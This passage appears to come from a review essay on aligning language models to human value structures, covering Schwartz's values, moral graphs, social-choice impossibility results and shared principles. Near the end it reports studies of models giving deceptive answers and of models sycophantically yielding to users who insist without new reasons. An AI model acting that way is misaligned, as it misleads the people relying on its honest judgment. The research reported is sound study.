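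Kang and colleagues tested whether side effects are predictable. They gave two small models 100 invented roles, such as an energy manager with a certain personality, and also strengthened individual features of the models' activations. From the resulting changes, they drew a graph showing which of 17 values affect which others. They then tested the graph on 25 new roles and different questions.

| | Graph drawn from the model | Graph based on Schwartz's theory |
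|---|---|---|
| Values predicted to change that did | 57–74% | 43–51% |
| Values not predicted to change that did anyway | 46–56% | 50–60% |

The ranges cover two models and two ways of changing their values. A model's own graph predicted side effects better than the one based on Schwartz's theory, but about half of the values that should have stayed the same changed anyway. A developer who relied on either graph would see many unexpected changes. The test also counted any change as a success, so it doesn't show whether strengthening a value weakened its opposite.

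### Values derived from models' own answers

Schwartz developed his list to describe people, and models' answers may vary in other ways. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore started from text that models had written. They used language models to extract the opinions in this text, name the values behind those opinions and remove duplicates. They then measured these values in 33 models, each under 21 prompts that emphasised different values, which gave 693 artificial respondents. Principal component analysis reduced the values to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

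This study does test relations among values. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another, and all three correlated negatively with risk-taking. The five factors also fitted a circle, with rule-following opposite risk-taking. But five points can be arranged around a circle in only 12 distinct orders, so this test is much easier to pass than one using Schwartz's 10 or 19 values. Ye and colleagues did not measure the same factors in people, so the study doesn't show whether the relations are human-like.

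The relations may partly come from the method. Models answered prompts that included instructions to emphasise certain values, and another language model scored the answers. If the scoring model associates caution with responsibility, it could score the same answer highly on both and create a correlation between them.

Ye and colleagues argue that their five factors describe models better than Schwartz's values do. Their system scored 0.68 on a common measure of fit, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four higher-order values and 0.23 for the ten basic ones. Researchers usually want at least 0.90, so none of these is a good fit. The comparison also favoured the new system, because Ye and colleagues had chosen the individual values from models' text and matched them to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning.

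### A large study of levels

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They asked each model 150,000 questions across 625 scenarios and converted both the models' and people's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They treated each model's answers as a cloud of points in a ten-dimensional space, and did the same for each country. To measure the distance between two clouds, they used

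W₂² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₂^½ Σ₁ Σ₂^½)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the averages, μ₁ and μ₂. The second depends on the tables Σ₁ and Σ₂, which record how much each value varies and how the values vary together.

The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. The first term accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared distance between models and people, so this finding is mainly about how strongly models express each value. A model could be far from every country and still have the same correlations among its values as people do.

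The small second term doesn't show that the relations match, because when scores hardly vary, even completely wrong correlations add little to the distance. Zhang and colleagues report data for 21 representative models, and the answers of 11 varied less than those of any country. The researchers used the tables to measure this spread and did not compare the correlations separately.

When scenarios put models under economic or social pressure, the values that changed most were power, stimulation and hedonism, while universalism and benevolence changed little. These groups lie in different parts of Schwartz's circle, but this is also a finding about individual values rather than the relations among them, because two values can both change easily without one affecting the other.

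### Whether human-like structure improves conduct

Even a model with a perfectly human value structure might behave no better than one without it. The best evidence that human-like relations can help comes from older research on learners much simpler than today's chatbots. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied relations among acts rather than among values. They asked people to rate how moral 50 acts were, from 0 to 100, and to judge how similar the acts were to one another. They then gave a learning program a fixed table of similarities and had it learn by trial and error which acts people approved of.

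In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten acts and received a reward close to the act's moral score. It used the similarity table to predict the scores of acts it hadn't tried:

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y holds the scores the program has received, K holds the similarities among the acts it has tried, and K* holds their similarities to the new acts. Suppose the program has tried only stealing sweets, which scored −10 on a scale where 0 is neutral. If its table gives shoplifting a similarity of 0.9 to stealing sweets, it predicts −9 and avoids shoplifting. If the similarity is 0.1, it predicts −1 and may have to shoplift to find out that people object.

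The researchers took similarity tables from 16 text-embedding models and several versions of GPT. Programs whose tables were closer to people's earned higher rewards and chose fewer acts that people rated below 50. They also did better on 25 acts they had not encountered during learning. The results were similar when the researchers replaced morality with other qualities, including honesty and fairness, but for an act's difficulty, a more human-like table brought no significant benefit on new acts. Human-like similarities help with human values in particular. When the reward was the number of characters in the act's description, they were not the best guide.

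In the experiment, the program learns from the table how acts are related and from the rewards which ones are good. If stealing sweets had scored +10, the same table would have led the program to predict +9 for shoplifting. A good table reduces the number of rewards the program needs, but it would help a program learn a cruel person's values just as efficiently.

The benefit was much weaker in actual language models. Wynn and colleagues had nine chat models choose acts after seeing the rewards for earlier choices. Models with more human-like similarity judgements earned slightly higher rewards (a correlation of 0.10) and made slightly fewer immoral choices (−0.16). Most of the models made almost no immoral choices, probably because of their earlier training, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers also averaged the moral ratings, which came from English-speaking Americans,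 so the experiment doesn't show whether shared similarities help a system learn the values of people who disagree.

There is still reason to expect that relations among values would help too. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that systems that learn values from behaviour usually represent them as a single score for each outcome, which loses information about how one value depends on another. A system with that information might infer values it has never observed, though the paper supports this with an argument rather than an experimental result.

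Researchers have begun to use the relations among values when steering models. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) measures a person's values with Schwartz's questionnaire and steers a model towards that profile. Adding too many directions at once is impractical, so the method relies on the circle, where strengthening one value should also move the answer towards neighbouring values and away from opposing ones. The person's profile still determines which values to strengthen, so the method targets the content of that person's values and uses the relations to get there with fewer adjustments.

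Ye and colleagues trained a model using their five-factor system, and it scored higher for harmlessness than one trained using Schwartz's values (−1.26 compared with −1.40), with almost the same helpfulness. But the training rewarded the model for expressing each value at a set level, so it targeted the content of the values rather than the relations among them. Their system also correctly predicted which of two models was safer 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for Schwartz's four higher-order values, though the margins of error overlap. These predictions were also based on the levels of the values.

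No one seems to have trained a model to reproduce the relations among people's values and then tested whether it behaves better. Zheng and colleagues leave the link between value structure and behaviour to future work. A convincing experiment would need a control model, trained in the same way but with the relations scrambled. Yeste and Rosso used this kind of control for their value detector, comparing Schwartz's order with a random one.

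## From relations among values to a decision

An assistant that knows honesty and loyalty conflict still has to respond when the grandmother asks it about the cousin's job. Knowing about the conflict helps it look for a good answer. If it can persuade the cousin to tell her himself that evening, neither family gives up much, and both might accept the delay. But if no such option exists, the assistant has to put one value first, and the relation between them doesn't determine which.

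### When someone objects to every option

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single AI can satisfy every group's morality. In their model, M_g(c, a) is 1 if group g finds act a acceptable in context c, and 0 if it doesn't. The AI does a with probability π(a | c), and it is universally aligned if

π(a | c) > 0 only when M_g(c, a) = 1 for every group g

They assume that each group is consistent, that at least two groups disagree about some act, and that the AI can't avoid the problem by refusing to act. The result also requires a context in which every available act is unacceptable to at least one group, because groups that disagree about one act may both accept another. For example, the Harts accept telling the grandmother and the Moyas don't, but both may accept leaving it to the cousin. Contexts with no such option exist, and the Greek and Callatian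 sons with one father to bury may be in one.

Asking for less than full acceptance doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that groups can accept an act to any degree from 0 to 1, and that a policy satisfies group g if the average degree reaches a threshold τ_g:

Σ_a π(a | c) M_g(c, a) ≥ τ_g

An AI that edits a town's only newsletter might have to decide whether to name people convicted of minor crimes. One group values openness and scores naming 1 and silence 0. Another believes in second chances and scores them the other way round. Each group accepts only policies with an expected score of at least 0.9. If the AI names people with probability p, the first group needs p ≥ 0.9 and the second needs p ≤ 0.1. No policy satisfies both, and tossing a coin satisfies neither. The AI could understand perfectly how openness and mercy relate in each group's morality and still not know which policy to choose.

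With more groups, a compromise can fail everyone. Suppose that each of N groups gives its favourite act a 1 and every other group's favourite a lower score, ε. If the AI divides its choices equally among the favourites, each group's average is

ε + (1 − ε)/N

With ε = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, two groups would each get 0.6 and be satisfied, but three groups would each get 0.47 and be unsatisfied.

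Habib and colleagues are mistaken that an AI that maximises overall welfare has to divide its choices equally, because every division among the groups' favourites gives the same total satisfaction. The AI could alternate between two groups' favourites, which would give those groups a satisfaction of 0.6 each and the third group 0.2. Choosing between failing three groups slightly and failing one group badly requires a principle of fairness. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which they cite, doesn't provide one, because it is about whether voters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

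### Separate answers and shared outcomes

If the AI can treat each group differently, its policy becomes π(a | c, g), and satisfying one group no longer makes it harder to satisfy another. A mapping is most useful in this case, such as when an assistant helps a Greek and a Callatian plan separate funerals.

The AI doesn't need to know who belongs to which group if people can choose from several answers. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), a system that gives k answers can meet an alignment guarantee of k/(k + 1), which rises from 1/2 for one answer to 3/4 for three. But training a system to choose whole sets of answers is impractical because the number of possible sets grows quickly. Ten possible answers, for example, make 1,000 ordered sets of three.

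Neither approach helps the newsletter's editor. Printing two editions would not work, because the whole town would learn any name printed in either one. As with the two sons who have one father to bury, a mapping can explain each side's objection to the other, but it can't satisfy both.

Some people also care about what happens in other people's lives. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for social choice can always give each person the final say over some private matter and also respect every unanimous preference. His example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a less prudish neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he reads the book, "nobody" ranks above "the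 prude" because the prude would refuse, and "the neighbour" ranks above "nobody" because the neighbour would read it. But both men prefer "the prude" to "the neighbour", so each outcome ranks below another. Giving each person a separate answer can therefore fail to satisfy people who also care how an AI treats everyone else.

### Compromise on a circle

In 1980 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky proved that when people's positions lie on a circle, no rule for choosing a fair point between them can meet three conditions at once. If everyone has the same position, the rule must choose it. The rule must treat people equally, so exchanging two people's positions doesn't change the result. It must also be continuous, so a tiny change in someone's position never makes the result jump.

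For two people, the proof starts with both walking once around the circle side by side. They always agree, so the group's choice also goes around once. Now suppose one person starts later and later, until the other finishes the circle before that person sets off. This gradual change can't alter how many times the choice goes around, so the total is still one. But the rule treats both people equally, so each solo walk must take the choice around the same whole number of times, w. Then w + w = 1, which is impossible for a whole number.

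Schwartz arranges values in a circle, but this doesn't rule out a fair compromise between value systems, because people's priorities don't have to be points on the circle. A person's priorities can be a list of weights, one for each value. If one person gives tradition 0.7 and self-direction 0.3, and another does the reverse, their average gives each value 0.5. Averaging weights is continuous, treats people equally and respects unanimity.

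The theorem would apply if a developer reduced each person's values to a single direction on the circle and ignored how strongly she held them. If two people's directions were opposite, the two points halfway between them would be equally good compromises, and a slight change in one person's direction could make the choice jump from one point to the other. An average would still work if nobody's direction fell within some stretch of the circle, because all the directions would then lie along an arc with two ends.

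Averaging weights has other problems. The weights need a common scale, and a method such as variance normalisation can provide one only by making a moral assumption. An average may also fail to settle what to do, since giving honesty and loyalty a weight of 0.5 each doesn't determine what the assistant should say to the grandmother.

### The moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes an alignment target that uses relations among values to reach decisions. The target is called a *moral graph*. Its points are values, and its arrows show which values people consider wiser in a particular context.

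To make values specific, they define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out anything that matters only as a means. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quiet reflects something she values for its own sake. A *values card* lists several things a person attends to in this way. "Honesty" has more than one card, because one person attends to weaknesses in the evidence, another to how people might misunderstand her words, and a third to whether the words feel true to herself.

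Klingefjord and colleagues count value v as wiser than value u in a context if people who learn to choose by v no longer need u there. They may no longer need u because v clarifies what was important about it, or because v balances it with something else that matters. For instance, a value about when to put honesty before tact could replace a simpler commitment to honesty.

They tested the process on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant discussed one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking about a boy who won't do his homework, or someone asking about the weapons carried by the January 6 rioters. GPT-4 interviewed the participants and wrote their values cards. It also wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and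 participants said whether these people had become wiser. If a majority said yes, an arrow from the first value to the second was added to the graph. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

In one part of the graph, participants agreed that igniting a child's curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline when dealing with motivation. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed the better way to reach it. Participants saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment, and considered the two important in different ways.

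To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. In its standard form, the score of value v is

s(v) = (1 − δ)/n + δ Σ s(u)/L(u)

where n is the number of values, the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. The constant δ is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows shares its score equally among all the values. The table ranks the three parenting values together, then adds an imaginary arrow from curiosity to a healthy family environment.

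| Value | Discipline → curiosity only | With curiosity → family added |
|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Healthy family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

The last column shows why they chose this method. Curiosity and family each have one incoming arrow, so counting arrows would produce a tie. PageRank puts family first because its arrow comes from a value that people already consider wiser than another. In the study, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top of the ranking in this way as more people took part, while its position by direct votes got slightly worse. It was the most common value among women who said they had had or considered an abortion.

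In the middle column, curiosity scores higher than family, although participants had not judged either wiser than the other, and family ties with discipline, although nobody had compared the two. This is a weakness of PageRank, which produces a complete ranking even where people's judgments don't support one. Klingefjord and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking the values separately for each context, but it remains if unrelated values share a context.

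### Why the arrows can guide a choice

A table of similarities would give the same distance between discipline and curiosity whichever was wiser. Reversing the arrow in the graph swaps their scores, giving discipline 0.48 and curiosity 0.26, so the graph avoids the inversion problem that made persons A and B look identical.

The moral graph includes judgments that one value should replace another, so, like a table of which values override which, it is a content target built from relations. It differs from a simple ranking because the order can change with the context and some pairs have no order. Its 100 arrows directly connect less than 3 per cent of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values.

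Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even if others had judged another value wiser. About three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants were rating the interviews and the graph, so these figures don't show whether people would like what an AI does with the graph.

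The stories may also have influenced the answers. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the graph. Researchers could test this by showing other participants an equally persuasive story about a parent who gives up on curiosity and discovers discipline. If a majority approved of that change too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the participants' values.

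Some of the agreement may come from what the cards leave out. One participant began by calling abortion murder, and GPT-4 turned her views into a card about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage people to follow a false religion. When GPT-4 asked whether the card was right for its conversations with her, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," but the card didn't include that condition. A Muslim could accept the card as written, but the participant had rejected using it for Muslims. Like the prude in Sen's example, she cared about how the system treated other people.

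Klingefjord and colleagues think that many conflicts disappear once people look past slogans or specify the context, and that a balancing value can settle many others. They left out the conflicts that remained, about 4 per cent of cases. They also found one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value, and ignored its arrows. If three values formed a cycle and had no other arrows, PageRank would give each a third of the total score, so none would rank above the others. For such conflicts, they suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting. Separate models wouldn't help the newsletter's editor, and a vote would let the larger group win.

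### What has followed

*OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the early results, describes the original aim as one model that people across ideologies and cultures would all consider wise. No one seems to have published a test of a model trained on the graph that the 500 Americans produced. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord sought money to train an open model on synthetic data and promised an academic paper. The Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B* in 2024, but without a paper. It was trained on synthetic conversations in which a language model had identified what deserved attention, so its values didn't come from the arrows in the participants' graph.

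*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for "thick models of value", which record why people hold their values and how those values support one another. A list of preferences can show that someone ranks honesty above comfort, but not that she values honesty because it makes trust possible. An AI that knew the reason might handle new cases better, for instance by recognising that a surprise party needn't damage trust. Edelman and colleagues want to apply such models to companies, markets and governments as well as AI, but describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

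In a discussion of the original paper, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, one reader suggested that its success came less from the format of the values than from the language model that turned them into answers. This is plausible, because a model given a card about looking for signs of genuine curiosity has to rely mostly on its own common sense. One could test how much the arrows contribute by removing or reversing them while keeping the model and the cards the same.

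### The case for shared principles

The main alternative to aligning AI to the relations among values is aligning it to principles that people with different moralities can all accept. The philosopher John Rawls called such agreement an *overlapping consensus*. A Christian might support religious freedom because nobody can force true faith, a utilitarian because persecution causes misery, and a follower of Kant because people should govern their own lives. They can all rely on the principle without agreeing on why it is right or first finding a mapping between their moralities.

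Gabriel gives another reason to seek such agreement. Even if developers became confident that one moral theory was true, they could not reliably convince everyone else, and building it into an AI would impose it on people who disagree. A shared principle avoids much of this problem because people can find reasons for it within their own traditions.

Shared principles also help an AI decide how to act. If a user asks for help in humiliating a disabled neighbour, the AI can refuse on the basis of a principle against cruelty, which a table of relations doesn't provide. Principles based on widely approved behaviour, such as helping one's family, can also serve as anchors.

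A 2026 proposal would base AI constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave, on a short list of such principles. A constitution would start with "value-facts" found across civilisations, for example that cruelty for fun is wrong and the helpless deserve protection, and derive its rules from them. The proposal's main evidence is C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which collected similar moral teachings from Egyptian, Hindu, Chinese, Norse and other sources. If such values really appear everywhere, nobody could easily dismiss the constitution as the ideology of one company or country. A model could also reason from them in situations that its rules don't cover.

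On this view, moral disagreements are mostly about how to apply shared values. Saudi Arabia, for example, was one of eight countries that abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. It objected to provisions on religious freedom and marriage, but it didn't reject justice or mercy. This explanation works less well for South Africa, which abstained to protect apartheid. Its government could praise justice while denying most of the population equal standing, and whether everyone is owed the same justice is too important to treat as a detail of application.

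### Where shared principles run out

Like Waldner's kernel, a list of shared values shrinks as more people are included. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that whatever remains, such as justice or welfare, is too vague for an AI to act on. Opponents and supporters of abortion can agree to protect the innocent. The Harts and the Moyas can both list honesty and loyalty, but the assistant can't tell from the list which comes first. An unordered list of shared values therefore leaves open many of the same decisions that a relational target does.

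Rawls's method is less vulnerable to this objection than a search for values that everyone already holds. Rawls worked out principles first and then asked whether people with different moralities could come to support them. A developer could propose a new principle, such as that an AI should never help keep a secret from someone the secret endangers, and ask both families whether they could accept it. But Rawls sought principles for the basic institutions of a democratic society, and expected agreement only among people willing to cooperate on fair terms. Agreement on advice about family secrets would be harder to reach, especially worldwide.

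Different people also draw up different lists. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) proposes survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth, and finds support for them in philosophical traditions around the world. Lewis's list has a heading for mercy, which isn't one of these five, but none for education. Lewis took his examples from whatever sources were at hand and said he was not trying to prove the values valid by showing that people agree on them. His collection is weaker evidence of agreement than a systematic sample of societies, because someone looking for agreement in many old texts will probably find it.

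Training on broad principles may also change what a model says more than what it does. In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026), Endo trained six versions of three families of models to reason from universal principles such as justice and human dignity. Reviewers rated the moral reasoning of all six more highly afterwards. Endo then tested the models in roles that explicitly permitted deception. GPT-4o's rate of deceptive answers fell from 62.5 to 12.5 per cent in Japanese and from 45 to 22.5 per cent in English. But a large Llama model still gave deceptive answers to 87.5 per cent of the prompts, and the rate for a large Qwen model rose from 22.5 to 37.5 per cent, though that rise could be chance because there were only 40 prompts. Endo used a lighter form of training for Llama and Qwen than for GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference. Training a model on the relations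 among values could have the same problem, since the model might describe a conflict between values well and then ignore it when it acts.

### Who chooses the people and the questions

Both kinds of target depend on whose values are included. Suppose the organisers invite 60 Harts and 40 Moyas to vote on whether honesty is wiser than loyalty in family matters, and everyone follows their family's priorities. The moral graph gets an arrow towards honesty. If they invite 40 Harts and 60 Moyas instead, the arrow points towards loyalty, even though neither family's values have changed. In a search for shared principles, an added group can remove a principle from the list by rejecting it. That protects minorities from principles they reject, but it could also let a group that approves of slavery remove the principle against it.

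The organisers also choose the questions, the contexts and the model that conducts the interviews. LaCroix sees this as a matter of power. Companies and regulators know how an AI works and can change it, while the people it affects often can't inspect it or challenge its decisions. In predictive policing, for example, a model trained on past arrests may send more officers to districts the police already watched closely. The residents bear the consequences but have little say in what the model should aim for, and better information about how their values fit together wouldn't give them more.

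One response is to seek agreement on a fair procedure and let people keep disagreeing about values. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who decides, but points out that some participants will still have more expertise and influence, and that the system may not do what the procedure decided. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that projects collecting values from the public can fall short of democratic legitimacy. For instance, the 500 Americans could judge the moral graph but could not make a company use it.

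Language models may reduce the public's role further. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. It warns that as developers replace human judges with synthetic data and AI judges, people may lose ways to contest a model's values. The move from the moral graph to WiseLLama is an example. Participants in the moral graph could at least reject a card or vote against a story, but nobody could do either in WiseLLama's artificial conversations.

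### Showing disagreement or settling it

If neither the relations among values nor shared principles settle a question, an AI could explain the disagreement and leave the choice to the user. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can hide clusters of people with incompatible values. For example, advising the grandmother's relatives to "balance honesty with kindness" would hide from them that one family rejects what the other considers decent. Habib and colleagues want developers to collect information that makes such conflicts visible. Developers could ask people which answers they find acceptable and which they would veto, instead of asking which of two answers they prefer. This would also show whether any answer is acceptable to everyone, which people's favourites alone can't show.

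Models may fail to keep a disagreement visible when a user wants approval. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) tested this with conversations in which a user made a debatable claim and then insisted on it without giving new reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4 per cent of 100. Coders found that only 18.4 per cent of Claude's changes of position and 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's rested on new evidence, an argument or a value that the conversation hadn't yet considered. The models resisted most on factual questions and least on personal and professional ones, where relations among values would matter most.

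Both models are now old. In a third of the conversations, the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not always a serious fault. The coders also counted unclear cases as giving in to pressure, which probably makes the models look worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason to change one's mind. A coder who accepts only scientific evidence will judge a model differently from one who also accepts religious teaching or lived experience. They suggest reporting separate scores for different standards, but a developer training a model still has to choose which scores to improve.

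Showing a disagreement can also do harm. An assistant that presented stoning as one respectable response to adultery would be treating it as an open question whether killing the victim is acceptable. Deciding which disagreements deserve a balanced presentation requires judging the positions themselves, and people will disagree about those judgments too.

When an AI acts on people's behalf instead of advising them, even presenting their disagreement well may only postpone the decision. The newsletter's editor could print a careful account of why readers disagree about naming offenders, but it would still have to print the names or leave them out.
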